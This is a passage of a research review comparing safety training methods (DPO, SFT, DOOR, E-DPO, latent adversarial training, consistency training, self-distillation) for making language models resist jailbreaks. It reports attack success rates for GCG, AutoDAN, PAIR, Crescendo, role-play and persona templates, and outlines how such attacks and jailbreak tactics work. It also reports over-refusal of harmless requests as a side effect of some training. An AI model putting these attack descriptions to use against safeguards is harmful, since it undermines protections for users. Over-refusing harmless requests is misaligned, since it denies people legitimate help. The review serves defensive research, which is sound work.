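After DPO, both models still refused nearly all plain requests, but persona templates worked much more often. On the 300 Do-Anything-Now prompts, the larger model failed to refuse 19 after SFT and 93 after DPO. Latif and colleagues found almost no change between the SFT and final versions of OLMo 3, but they tested only plain requests. The Tülu 3 results suggest that such a test can miss a large loss of resistance to jailbreaks. The loss was smaller in the largest Tülu 3 model (405 billion parameters), whose average was 87.7 after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 in the final version.

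A shortage of safety prompts doesn't explain the loss. About 111,000 of the 939,000 SFT prompts concerned safety or other requests that a model should decline, and the DPO pool had a slightly larger share, about 64,000 of 425,000. The preference labels may explain more of it. Lambert and colleagues extended the method behind UltraFeedback, whose criteria don't include harm. If similar criteria determined the DPO labels, a detailed answer could have been preferred to a refusal even when the prompt was a jailbreak.

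DPO also made the models much more useful. The 8B model's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.4 to 33.5, and its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, rose from 72.8 to 81.1. Better instruction-following may have made the persona templates more effective, as probably happened in the small-model pairs. The last stage also fits this explanation, because it rewarded only correct mathematics and exact instruction-following, and the 8B model lost almost another 8 points on Do-Anything-Now.

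Part of the loss may be less serious than it looks, because WildGuard classified responses by whether the model refused, not by whether the answer would help an attacker. XSTest scores rose after DPO, perhaps because the models refused fewer harmless requests.

The SFT scores also indicate how well a model can do on safety tests without preference training. Tülu 3 8B averaged 93.1 after SFT alone, compared with 75.2 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained from the same pretrained weights with a recipe that includes DPO. This comparison favours Tülu 3 because Lambert and colleagues used these safety tests during development and held none out for the final evaluation. The fall between SFT and DPO is stronger evidence because both versions had that advantage.

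### How the loss can fall while a refusal becomes less likely

DPO can make refusals rarer even when every chosen answer is a refusal, because its loss depends only on the gap between the shifts s(y_w) and s(y_l).

Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen refusal by 2 and that of the rejected robbery plan by 20. The gap is then 18, and the loss falls from 0.69 to −log σ(0.1 × 18) = 0.15. The loss has improved even though the refusal is now about a seventh as likely. If the refusal's probability started at 60%, it is now 8%. The plan has practically disappeared, so nearly all of the other 92% is now on answers that aren't in the pair. Some of them may be harmless refusals in other words, but others may be new versions of the plan.

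Zhao and colleagues explain why training may not correct this. For one pair, each step of DPO moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,w\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The factor w controls the size of the step. It is 0.5 when training starts and 0.14 in the example above, so the pair now has less than a third of its original influence, even though the refusal has become less likely. Once the harmful answer is unlikely enough, DPO does little to make the refusal more likely.

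Their other criticism is that DPO does not directly lower the probability of answers outside the chosen and rejected pair. In SFT, raising the probability of one answer lowers all the others, because probabilities must sum to one. In the DPO formula, the terms that do this for the chosen and rejected answers cancel, so an update may even raise the probability of a third answer by accident. The analysis is simplified, since it treats a whole answer as a single choice from a list, whereas real answers share most of their words.

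Measurements on trained models support at least part of the argument. Zhao and colleagues gave each model the opening of a harmful answer and measured the probability that it would continue with refusal tokens. This probability was lower for the DPO model than for the original model, and much higher for a model trained with SFT on refusals that follow harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues proposed.

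### Separating the refusal from the penalty

Zhao and colleagues replace the comparison with two separate terms. They call the method Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta\big(y_w\mid x\oplus y_{l,<k}\big)-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,s(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The term on the left is SFT on the refusal, except that the prompt x ends with the opening of the harmful answer. The symbol ⊕ joins the two texts, and the random number k sets the length of the opening. The term on the right lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model, and its influence fades as that answer becomes unlikely. The refusal term's influence doesn't depend on how likely the harmful answer is, so training keeps making the refusal more likely.

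A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the words that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot". Although W-DOOR is an alternative to DPO, it uses a DPO-trained model to find these words. Each token's weight is the ratio of its probability under that model to its probability under the reference model, raised to the power 1/5 in the main experiments. A token that DPO made 32 times more likely therefore counts double.

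Zhao and colleagues took the harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and another public set, and got the harmful answers from a copy of the model they had retrained to comply. To keep the model useful, they added ordinary instructions that made up 80% of the total loss. The table gives attack success rates in percent, first for Llama 3 8B and then for Gemma 2 2B. The SFT row uses the same harmful openings as DOOR.

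| Training | Harmful opening supplied | GCG | AutoDAN | Several turns (Crescendo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 / 34.6 | 30.7 / 19.0 | 19.8 / 9.8 | 52.1 / 55.4 |
| SFT | 7.1 / 1.0 | 14.3 / 15.6 | 13.6 / 2.0 | 51.1 / 50.5 |
| DPO | 21.0 / 6.0 | 13.3 / 14.8 | 13.8 / 4.8 | 52.1 / 44.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 / 0.9 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 9.5 / 1.5 | 48.9 / 52.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 / 0.5 | 9.3 / 10.3 | 8.8 / 2.0 | 44.7 / 34.7 |

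SFT and DPO differ by one point under GCG on either model. SFT does much better when the attacker supplies the start of the answer, and DPO does somewhat better against Crescendo on Gemma. On this evidence, DPO offers no general advantage over SFT.

The comparison between SFT and DOOR is more useful here, because DOOR is roughly the same SFT plus a penalty on the harmful answer. Adding the penalty cut GCG's success by 5 points in both models and AutoDAN's by 4 points in Llama. Training on rejected answers therefore does seem to add protection beyond training on refusals alone, provided that a separate term keeps the refusals likely. ORPO, which also has both terms, protected better than SFT in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. The benefit is modest, though, and DOOR did slightly worse than SFT against Crescendo on Gemma.

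DPO also had larger side effects. Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell from 53.6 to 47.8 after DPO but only to 51.3 after SFT. Llama's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 40.9% to 45.6% after DPO, and stayed within about a point of the original after SFT and DOOR. W-DOOR's extra protection came with a rise to 44.0%. During W-DOOR training, however, over-refusal and the success of supplied openings fell together. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that longer training can help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

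Two features of the experiment favour their conclusion. The supplied-opening test closely resembles the openings in the SFT and DOOR training data, and all methods used the same learning rate, although DPO may work better with another. A different kind of defence, which alters the model's internal activations when they start to represent harmful content, did better on three of the four attacks. A released version of Llama 3 8B with this defence had an ASR of 4.5% under GCG, 0% under AutoDAN and 21.3% under Crescendo, but it was much weaker against supplied openings, at 33.8%.

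### The pull of the reference model

RLHF and DPO share another limit, which comes from the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At the optimum that Rafailov and colleagues derived, the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β). Let H be the harmful answers to a request and S the safe ones, and suppose the safe answers all score Δ higher. Dividing one probability by the other gives

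$$\frac{\pi^*(H)}{\pi^*(S)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(H)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)}\;e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

If the reference model assigns harmful answers a probability of one half, the ratio on the right is 1. With a reward gap of 2 and β at 1, the odds of a harmful answer fall to e⁻², or 0.135, which is a probability of about 12%. Even when training has fully met its objective in this way, an attacker who samples ten answers has a 72% chance of getting at least one harmful one.

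Under the same formula, preference training multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by a fixed factor for a given reward gap, so any weakness in the SFT model carries over. With a gap of 2, if SFT has already cut harmful answers to 1%, preference training cuts them to about 0.14%. But if a jailbreak prompt makes the reference model comply 90% of the time and the gap stays at 2, the final model still complies 55% of the time.

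With β at 0.1, the same reward gap would leave almost no harmful answers, but the model would drift more on everything else. The formula also describes an ideal optimum. On a finite set of pairs, the DPO loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens, so long training can push a model past that optimum.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that this pull helps keep jailbreaks possible. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as making a bomb, and a query, the wording around it. An attacker can change only the query. The concept determines which answers are possible, and safety training makes the harmful ones less likely without removing them. A model counts as jailbroken when the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold p. Su and colleagues prove that an attacker can find a working query with a probability of at least

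$$1-\gamma_s\Big(1-\Phi\big(a+\epsilon\sqrt{n-1}\big)\Big),\qquad a\approx\frac{|E_h|-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

Here n is the number of possible answers, |E_h| is the number of harmful ones, ε is how far a new query can shift the model's output, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity γ_s measures how strongly training favours outputs beyond the attacker's reach, compared with picking an output at random. With 1,001 possible answers, 50 of them harmful, and with p = 5%, ε = 0.05 and γ_s = 1, the attacker succeeds at least 92% of the time.

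Su and colleagues' heading for the theorem, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", overstates what it proves. In the example, the bound drops below zero once γ_s passes about 13, and it then gives no information about the attacker's chances. Safety training aims to favour safe outputs strongly, so γ_s could be far higher than 13 in a well-trained model. The theorem does explain why a few safe answers may not be enough when harmful answers can take very many forms.

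### Changing what the reference model sees

Su and colleagues' remedy, E-RLHF, gives the reference model a safer version of each harmful prompt. In the main experiments, they put one sentence in front of it: "Please ensure your response adheres to community guidelines and ethical standards:". The model in training still sees the original prompt. In E-DPO, the version for preference pairs, the shift becomes

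$$s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_s)$$

where x_s is the prompt with the safety sentence. The rest of the loss stays the same. Suppose the sentence lowers the reference model's share of harmful answers from 50% to 20%. With the same reward gap of 2 and β at 1, the optimum now leaves 3.3% harmful answers instead of 12%. For each pair, the model has to widen the gap between refusal and harmful answer by as much as the safety sentence would have widened it, and then further still. Su and colleagues point out the similarity to context distillation, the last stage of Llama 2's safety training, which also taught a model to behave as if a safety instruction were present.

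The researchers started from a public SFT model and trained it on a public preference dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated each prompt for harm from 1 to 10, and they added the safety sentence to those rated 6 or above. On HarmBench, the average attack success rate over plain requests and ten kinds of attack was 44.47% for the SFT model, 42.00% after DPO and 36.95% after E-DPO. DPO made the model safer on plain requests and against five attacks, including GCG and PAIR, but less safe against the other five, including persuasive rewording and jailbreak templates written by people. E-DPO had a lower attack success rate than DPO on all eleven tests.

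The improvement from E-DPO depends heavily on the wording of the safety sentence. Su and colleagues tried four, which gave averages of 41.90%, 40.46%, 38.63% and 36.95%. They report the best as the main result, so 36.95% is probably somewhat optimistic, and the worst was no real improvement on DPO. When they trained only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, the difference shrank to less than two points, with DPO at 40.74% and E-DPO at 39.00%. When they also put the sentence in front of harmless prompts, three of the four versions did worse than ordinary DPO.

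E-DPO left the model almost as useful in general as DPO did. It scored 6.6 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.8 after DPO and 6.3 before either, but Su and colleagues don't report refusals of harmless requests. Adding a standard safety system prompt from the developer Mistral lowered the DPO model's ASR to 35.80%, slightly below E-DPO's without the prompt, and using both brought it to 30.70%. Users of an open model can delete the system prompt, but this doesn't undo E-DPO because it changes the weights.

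### Why studies of DPO disagree

Estimates of how much DPO protects against jailbreaks range from almost not at all to almost completely. Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, report that DPO lowered attack success on their ALKALI benchmark by only 3.6 points for Llama 3 8B and 3.4 for DeepSeek 7B. Goal-conditioned DPO, a variant presented at NAACL 2025 that trains a model to put its system prompt above the user's prompt, reportedly cut the attack success rate against Vicuna-7B from 67.1% to 5.0%. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, report that the rate fell from 59.7% to 3.0% for a system that screens requests about biology.

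Differences in the starting model can't explain most of the disagreement. Three of the studies applied DPO to a version of Llama 3 8B, and the table shows how much their results still differ. The starting model may help explain the Vicuna result, because Vicuna had no preference training for safety.

| Study | Test | ASR before DPO (%) | ASR after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | ALKALI benchmark | 67.4 | 63.8 |
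| Zhao and colleagues | Several turns (Crescendo) | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | AutoDAN | 19.8 | 13.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GCG | 30.7 | 13.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmful opening supplied | 54.7 | 21.0 |
| Meng and Zhang | Biology requests, with filters | 59.7 | 3.0 |

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the effect of one DPO recipe ranged from no change to a fall of 34 points, depending on the attack. Accurate studies of DPO could therefore report very different effects if they tested different attacks.

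ALKALI is an unusual test because only 2,700 of its 9,000 prompts are classed as jailbreaks. Another 3,000 are meant to take control of what the model writes, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, and 3,300 are meant to make its answers less accurate through poisoned data or misleading prompts. Learning to refuse harmful requests would do little against most of these. Khanna and colleagues report a single attack success rate for DPO across all the prompts, so it isn't clear how much jailbreak success alone fell.

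### Training prompts and overlap with the test

Khanna and colleagues took their preference pairs from ALKALI. Such overlap normally makes a defence look stronger than it is, so a fall of less than 4 points is surprising, and a weak training run is one possible explanation. Claude rewrote unsafe answers to make the pairs. If the rewritten answers served as the rejected ones, they may have differed from what Llama or DeepSeek would write, and making them less likely would then have had little effect on the models' own harmful answers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, who measured much larger falls, avoided this problem by using each model's own unsafe answers.

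Meng and Zhang's system has a different kind of overlap between training and testing. An automated attacker keeps rewriting prompts, and any prompt that gets through becomes a new preference pair or filter rule. This is a sensible way to maintain a defence, but a low success rate for the same attacker afterwards may mean only that the system has learned to block the kinds of prompts that attacker produces.

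Overlap can also arise by accident. Before cleaning the Tülu 3 data, Lambert and colleagues found that 54% of the Do-Anything-Now test prompts overlapped with a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. For another popular collection, which they didn't use, the figure was 90.3%.

### Filters around the model

The fall from 59.7% to 3.0% measures the combined effect of DPO and two filters. Meng and Zhang count an attack as successful only if it gets past a filter on the prompt, the model itself, and a filter on the answer. The filters look for listed words, near matches, long genetic sequences and, in some settings, sequences similar to those of known pathogens.

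The filters also changed between the two measurements. The front filter blocked 40% of prompts, up from 15%, and the filters' overall recall, the share of harmful prompts they caught, rose from 67% to 91%. Meng and Zhang's confidence intervals are consistent with about 560 prompts before training and 280 after, so the two rates may not come from the same set of prompts.

A smaller experiment is more informative about DPO. It used 60 prompts, and the front filter blocked the same 30% before and after training. Jailbreak success fell from 30% to 10%, and the share of safe prompts answered rose from 70% to 90%. That is still a good result, but if half the prompts were harmful, as in the filter test, the drop in jailbreak success amounts to six fewer successful attacks.

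### What the researchers were trying to show

Khanna and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Su and colleagues use DPO as a baseline for their own methods, while Meng and Zhang use it as part of their own system. The smallest effects of DPO come from papers that use it as a baseline, and the largest come from Meng and Zhang. This difference could arise without dishonesty, because researchers naturally spend more time tuning the methods they invented.

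The ALKALI paper's evidence for GRACE, its proposed alternative to DPO, is weak. Khanna and colleagues attribute DPO's poor result to the model's internal activations, in which jailbreak answers lay much closer to safe answers than ordinary unsafe answers did. GRACE trains the model to separate jailbreak answers from safe ones, and they report that it cut attack success by up to 39%. This is a relative reduction, so a starting rate of 67.4% would fall to about 41%. The separation in the activations doesn't confirm their explanation, because GRACE directly trains the model to produce it. The paper also defines one of its main measures so that higher values mean better separation, but reports higher values for the groups it describes as entangled.

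The Tülu 3 results deserve more weight for the same reason. Lambert and colleagues chose DPO for their own models and had no competing safety method to promote, yet they published scores in which DPO made those models easier to jailbreak.

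## Whether protection extends to attacks absent from training

Developers can train a model only on attacks they have collected or can generate, but attackers can invent new ones once the weights are public. An open model's developer also can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. The value of training on jailbreaks therefore depends on how well it protects against attacks that weren't used in training.

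Studies since 2024 suggest that protection usually extends to new requests and similar attacks, often fails against different kinds of attack, and is weakest in the hardest tests, which are conversations over several turns and attacks that keep rewriting the prompt until the trained model complies. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse the bank robbery request when a GCG string follows it. The easiest test is to put a GCG string after a different harmful request. A string from another search program is a harder test, and a role-play template or a translation is harder still because it works in a different way.

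### Jailbreaks collected from users

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how researchers built WildJailbreak, the public dataset behind several results in earlier sections. They took prompts from two public logs of chatbot conversations, using only single-message conversations that a moderation tool had flagged. They gave these prompts to a model with light safety training and kept about 16,850 that drew a harmful answer. They read about 200 of them and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the rest for those tactics and new ones, and found about 5,700 distinct tactics, such as putting a content warning before the harmful text or presenting it as a joke.

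A language model creates each new jailbreak by rewriting a plain harmful request using several tactics from this collection. Two filters discard rewrites that have drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. The dataset has 262,000 prompts with answers. Some prompts are plain harmful requests, some are the same kinds of request in disguise, and the rest are harmless requests that resemble one or the other. The harmless requests should discourage a model from refusing everything that looks like a jailbreak.

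The researchers also counted tactics in a sample of 500 prompts from the HH dataset and found an average of 1.8 per prompt, compared with 6.3 in the prompts from chatbot users. GPT-4 did the counting, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the difference suggests that training on the HH pairs exposes a model to few elaborately disguised requests.

*WildTeaming at Scale* reports that SFT on plain requests alone improved resistance to disguised ones, and that SFT on disguised requests helped with plain ones. Training on both worked best, and adding more safety data kept helping. This is evidence against the strictest version of the view that safety training teaches only refusal of plain requests. However, if the test prompts use the same tactics as the training prompts, a good score shows resistance to new combinations of known tactics, not to unknown tactics.

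The study also shows why training on one successful attack per request may not be enough. The researchers gave each attack 30 tries per request on Tulu 2 7B, a DPO-trained model, and measured how often it found at least one, two, three, four or five clearly different jailbreaks. The average of these five rates was 87.8% for their method, 62.1% for PAIR and 20.0% for AutoDAN. An attack that always finds one jailbreak and never a second would score 20%. A developer who trained only on AutoDAN's prompts would therefore miss most of the ways to jailbreak the model.

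### Attacks generated during training

A fixed set of jailbreaks becomes less useful for training as the model learns to refuse them, so R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps updating the attacks. It saves a GCG string for each harmful training request and improves the strings against the current model as training proceeds, which avoids starting each search from scratch. It then trains the model towards a refusal and away from the harmful answer, and includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

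Mazeika and colleagues reported that R2D2 resisted GCG better than any earlier defence, but they found no defence that worked against every attack. R2D2 also takes a lot of computation. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, estimate that it needed more than 6,500 times as many passes through the model as ordinary refusal training.

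Latent adversarial training avoids the slow search for text by changing the model's internal activations directly. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into an answer. For a harmful answer ỹ and a refusal y, each training step solves two problems in turn:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big),\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

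The loss L is low when the model is likely to give the stated answer. The problem on the left is to find the change δ to the activations, no larger than ε, that most strongly pushes the model towards the harmful answer. The problem on the right is to adjust the weights θ so that the model refuses even with that change in place. Sheshadri and colleagues changed activations at four layers, and only at the prompt's token positions. They hoped this would protect against many attacks at once, since different prompts might push the activations in similar directions.

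### New requests, longer strings and similar attacks

The best evidence on attacks close to the training data comes from Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*. They trained five open chat models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to refuse requests followed by GCG strings of a fixed length between 5 and 50 tokens. They used supervised fine-tuning on refusals, with no rejected answers, and on ordinary instructions. The test used 100 other requests and strings of up to 120 tokens.

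Training with 20-token adversarial strings reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every model, even against 120-token strings, which normally give an attacker more room to search. Training on shorter strings also took less time. Vicuna 7B took 13.8 hours to train with 20-token strings and 20.4 hours with 50-token strings.

A theorem in the paper suggests how the two lengths are related. It concerns a much simpler model, a one-layer linear transformer that learns a regression problem from N examples in its prompt. The attacker adds M further examples and alters them, within limits. The upper bound on the trained model's error includes the term

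$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\mathrm{test}}^2}{M_{\mathrm{train}}^4}\right)$$

where M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and testing. If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps this term the same. A regression model is a long way from a chat model, but the relationship also appeared in the experiments. Under GCG, the ASR had a correlation above 0.7 with the square root of the test length divided by the training length in all five chat models.

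The training also helped against four other programs that add strings to a request. Two of them almost stopped working in most cases. Results for the other two, BEAST and GCQ, varied more between models. Fu, Ding and colleagues warn that training on a single attack may not generalise well to unseen ones.

### Giving the same answer with and without the disguise

Unlike RLHF and DPO, consistency training directly requires a model that refuses the plain robbery request to refuse it inside a film script too. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected the model's response to a plain harmful request, then used SFT to train it to give the same response when the request was put inside a jailbreak. The method only works if the original response is a refusal, so they kept cases where the model refused the plain request but answered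 the jailbreak version. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model.

The DPO comparison used the answer to the plain request as the chosen answer and the answer to the disguised request as the rejected one. A third version used SFT on answers from an older model. The table gives results, in percent, for three of Google's open Gemma models. The harmful requests come from ClearHarm and WildGuardTest, and the last two columns show the share of harmless requests the model answered.

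| Model and training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, in jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, original | 71.3 | 44.4 | 74.4 | 93.3 |
| Consistency training | 3.5 | 17.4 | 72.1 | 90.5 |
| DPO | 1.8 | 13.3 | 73.3 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, original | 88.8 | 51.4 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Consistency training | 33.7 | 20.3 | 86.0 | 92.4 |
| DPO | 20.8 | 23.6 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
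| SFT on an older model's answers | 3.9 | 18.7 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Consistency training | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| DPO | 5.6 | 14.1 | 86.0 | 76.2 |
| SFT on an older model's answers | 6.1 | 17.4 | 83.3 | 69.9 |

All three methods reduced jailbreak success substantially. Consistency training and DPO both train the model on its own refusals, but DPO also uses rejected answers, so comparing the two helps show whether rejected answers add protection. In the two 27-billion-parameter models, DPO lowered the ASR by 2 to 5 points more than consistency training did. But Gemma 3 27B also refused about 14 more of the 105 harmless requests written in a jailbreak style when trained with DPO. In Gemma 2 2B, consistency training did slightly better than DPO on all four measures. The rejected answers therefore gave a small benefit in some models, and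 part of it may have come from refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak.

Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar trade-off. Consistency training reduced its attack success rate on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless jailbreak-style requests it answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out training examples of harmless requests that look harmful, and they expect that adding some would make this second drop smaller.

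They also tried making the model's activations on the disguised prompt match its activations on the plain one, but only for the tokens that both prompts end with. This reduced Gemma 3 27B's ASR on ClearHarm only to 56.3%, but the model then answered every harmless request in the jailbreak-style set. This version seems to recognise fewer jailbreaks but wrongly refuses fewer harmless requests.

The tests mixed jailbreaks used in training with new ones, and the paper gives only combined scores. For the three models in the table, ASR after SFT and DPO was higher on WildGuardTest than on ClearHarm in nearly every case. This might be because WildGuardTest's jailbreaks are less like those used in training, or because its requests are less clearly harmful. Separate scores for seen and unseen jailbreaks would help settle the question.

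### Different kinds of attack

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, tested R2D2 and their own method on a wider range of attacks. Their method uses SFT to train a model to assess each request before answering. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite about 5,000 harmful training requests in slang, in dialect and with persuasion techniques such as role play. Each training answer summarises what the user wants, identifies the category of harm and then refuses, with the reasoning supplied by GPT-4o-mini. For harmless requests, the training answer gives a similar assessment followed by the model's normal answer.

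The table shows ASRs for 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, in percent.

| Attack | Original | R2D2 | Safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 89 | 8 | 38 |
| AutoDAN | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| Told how to begin the answer | 92 | 16 | 0 |
| Role play | 72 | 63 | 2 |
| Request in French | 40 | 37 | 1 |
| PAIR | 70 | 60 | 0 |

R2D2 greatly reduced the success of GCG, the attack used in its training. It also reduced the success of prompts that told the model how to begin its answer, which makes sense because GCG searches for strings that make the model begin by agreeing. Role play, French and PAIR worked almost as well on R2D2 as on the original model. The figures for both models under GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR come from an earlier paper, so small differences in those rows mean little.

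Training on safety reasoning carried over much better to attacks that weren't in the training data, such as translation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate for requests in Malayalam fell from 38% to 3%. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on the same rewritten requests without the reasoning, the rate was still 25%. Writing out what the user wants may help a model recognize a harmful request it has been trained to refuse, even when the wording is unfamiliar. Role play was part of the training data, so the low success rate for role-play attacks isn't evidence of protection against a new kind of attack.

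These results need to be repeated before anyone relies on them. Nguyen and colleagues also added reasons to SFT, but this barely helped their Llama 3.1 8B against WildJailbreak prompts. They started from the pretrained model, whereas Yang and colleagues started from a finished chat model and trained it on disguised requests, which may explain part of the difference. PAIR's zero success rate is also surprising, since it is among the hardest attacks for most other defences to stop.

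Yang and colleagues tested the models' usefulness with mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, which would not show whether the models refused harmless requests that look harmful. Over-refusal is a risk with this kind of training. When trained without the harmless examples, both models scored zero on these tests and gave almost no harmful answers under any attack, probably because they refused nearly everything.

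Instructing the original Mistral model to assess requests first also reduced the ASR, to between 8% and 17% for role play and between 1% and 9% for French, depending on the instruction. Training is still necessary for an open model, because users can delete the instruction.

### What changing the activations adds

Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with a version that also used latent adversarial training and made similar changes to the numerical representations of the input tokens. Both versions trained on plain harmful requests, each paired with a refusal to learn and a harmful answer to avoid. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama 3 8B, in percent. In the many-shot attack, the prompt begins with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

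| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening supplied | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| AutoPrompt (another gradient attack) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Many-shot combined with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |

Refusal training (middle column) used pairs of good and bad answers to plain requests, much as preference training with DPO does, and included no jailbreak prompts. It still made four of the five attacks much less successful, so protection can extend from plain requests to attacks that work quite differently. PAIR, however, became slightly more successful.

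Adding changes to the activations reduced the ASR further under every attack, including PAIR. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, but its score on the MMLU exam fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. In similar tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, this method matched or outperformed R2D2 on all but one measure while using about 1/36 of the GPU time.

The true ASRs may be even lower, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most answers their judge marked as harmful were false positives. But they also found prompts by hand that could jailbreak the trained Llama 3 model. These 2024 tests covered only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method works on larger or newer models.

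### Conversations over several turns

Training on single messages seems to help much less when an attacker spreads the request over a conversation. Crescendo, an attack of this kind, worked almost as well after training as before on the small models that Wang and colleagues trained with R2D2. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it also worked almost as well on Llama 3 8B after SFT or DPO as it had before.

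A Crescendo conversation opens with harmless messages that a model should answer, and its harmful purpose becomes clear only from the messages taken together. Consistency training would be hard to apply to these conversations because it needs, for each disguised request, a plain version that the model already refuses, and most of the messages have no such version.

Yang and colleagues suggest adding requests split into harmless-looking parts to the safety data, and they expect reasoning about the user's intent to help, but they tested neither idea. Tests by Zhao and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since Crescendo worked less than half as often on the version of Llama 3 8B with a defence based on internal activations. A useful next experiment would be to train one copy of a model on harmful conversations and another on the same requests as single messages, then attack both with a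 different multi-turn method.

### Attacks that adapt to the trained model

PAIR can disguise a request differently after a refusal, so blocking one kind of prompt may only lead it to use another. In experiments by Fu, Ding and colleagues, training with 20-token GCG strings reduced PAIR's success from 84% to 42% on Vicuna 7B and from 71% to 25% on Qwen2.5 7B. Training with 50-token strings did no better, with rates of 55% and 26%. The same training completely stopped DeepInception, a template that hides the request inside a story. A developer who tested only DeepInception would therefore overestimate how well the protection extends to attacks without strings.

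Fu, Yu and colleagues, a different team, tested on-policy self-distillation in 2026. A frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher. It receives a safety instruction before each harmful request and an instruction that encourages a helpful answer before each harmless one. The model in training answers the same requests without the instructions. At each token of its answer, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The method resembles the context distillation used for Llama 2, but it corrects the model's own answers, including harmful ones, as the model writes them.

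The researchers applied it to five open reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families and compared it with SFT on refusals that each model wrote itself. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 159 HarmBench requests, in percent. Each cell gives the average ASR over all attempts, then the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Attack | Released model | SFT on its own refusals | Self-distillation |
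|---|---|---|---|
| Templates written by people | 31.5 / 100.0 | 1.4 / 90.6 | 0.7 / 61.6 |
| Harmful opening supplied | 13.0 / 21.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 11.0 / 39.0 | 1.5 / 14.5 | 1.0 / 8.8 |
| PAIR | 29.8 / 39.0 | 8.6 / 13.8 | 12.8 / 15.7 |

SFT reduced the average attack success rate of templates to almost zero, so self-distillation could lower it by less than a point. But for 90.6% of the requests, at least one template still worked after SFT, and self-distillation reduced this share to 61.6%. One or two templates that worked on nearly every request could produce this pattern. For an open model, the share of requests on which any template works is more relevant than the average success rate.

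Judge error could account for some of the 61.6%, though. The SFT model's average of 1.4% and any-attempt rate of 90.6% imply at least about 60 templates. With 60 attempts per request, a judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless answers would mark about 26% of requests as jailbroken even if the model never gave a harmful answer. People would need to read the flagged answers to see how many are actually harmful.

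Self-distillation was most effective when the attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer. After training, this attack never worked on Qwen3-8B or the 1.7-billion-parameter version. PAIR was the hardest attack to defend against. Its any-attempt success rate ranged from 39.0% to 67.3% on the five released models and from 15.7% to 45.9% after self-distillation. In three of the five models, including Qwen3-8B, SFT on the model's own refusals protected better against PAIR than self-distillation did.

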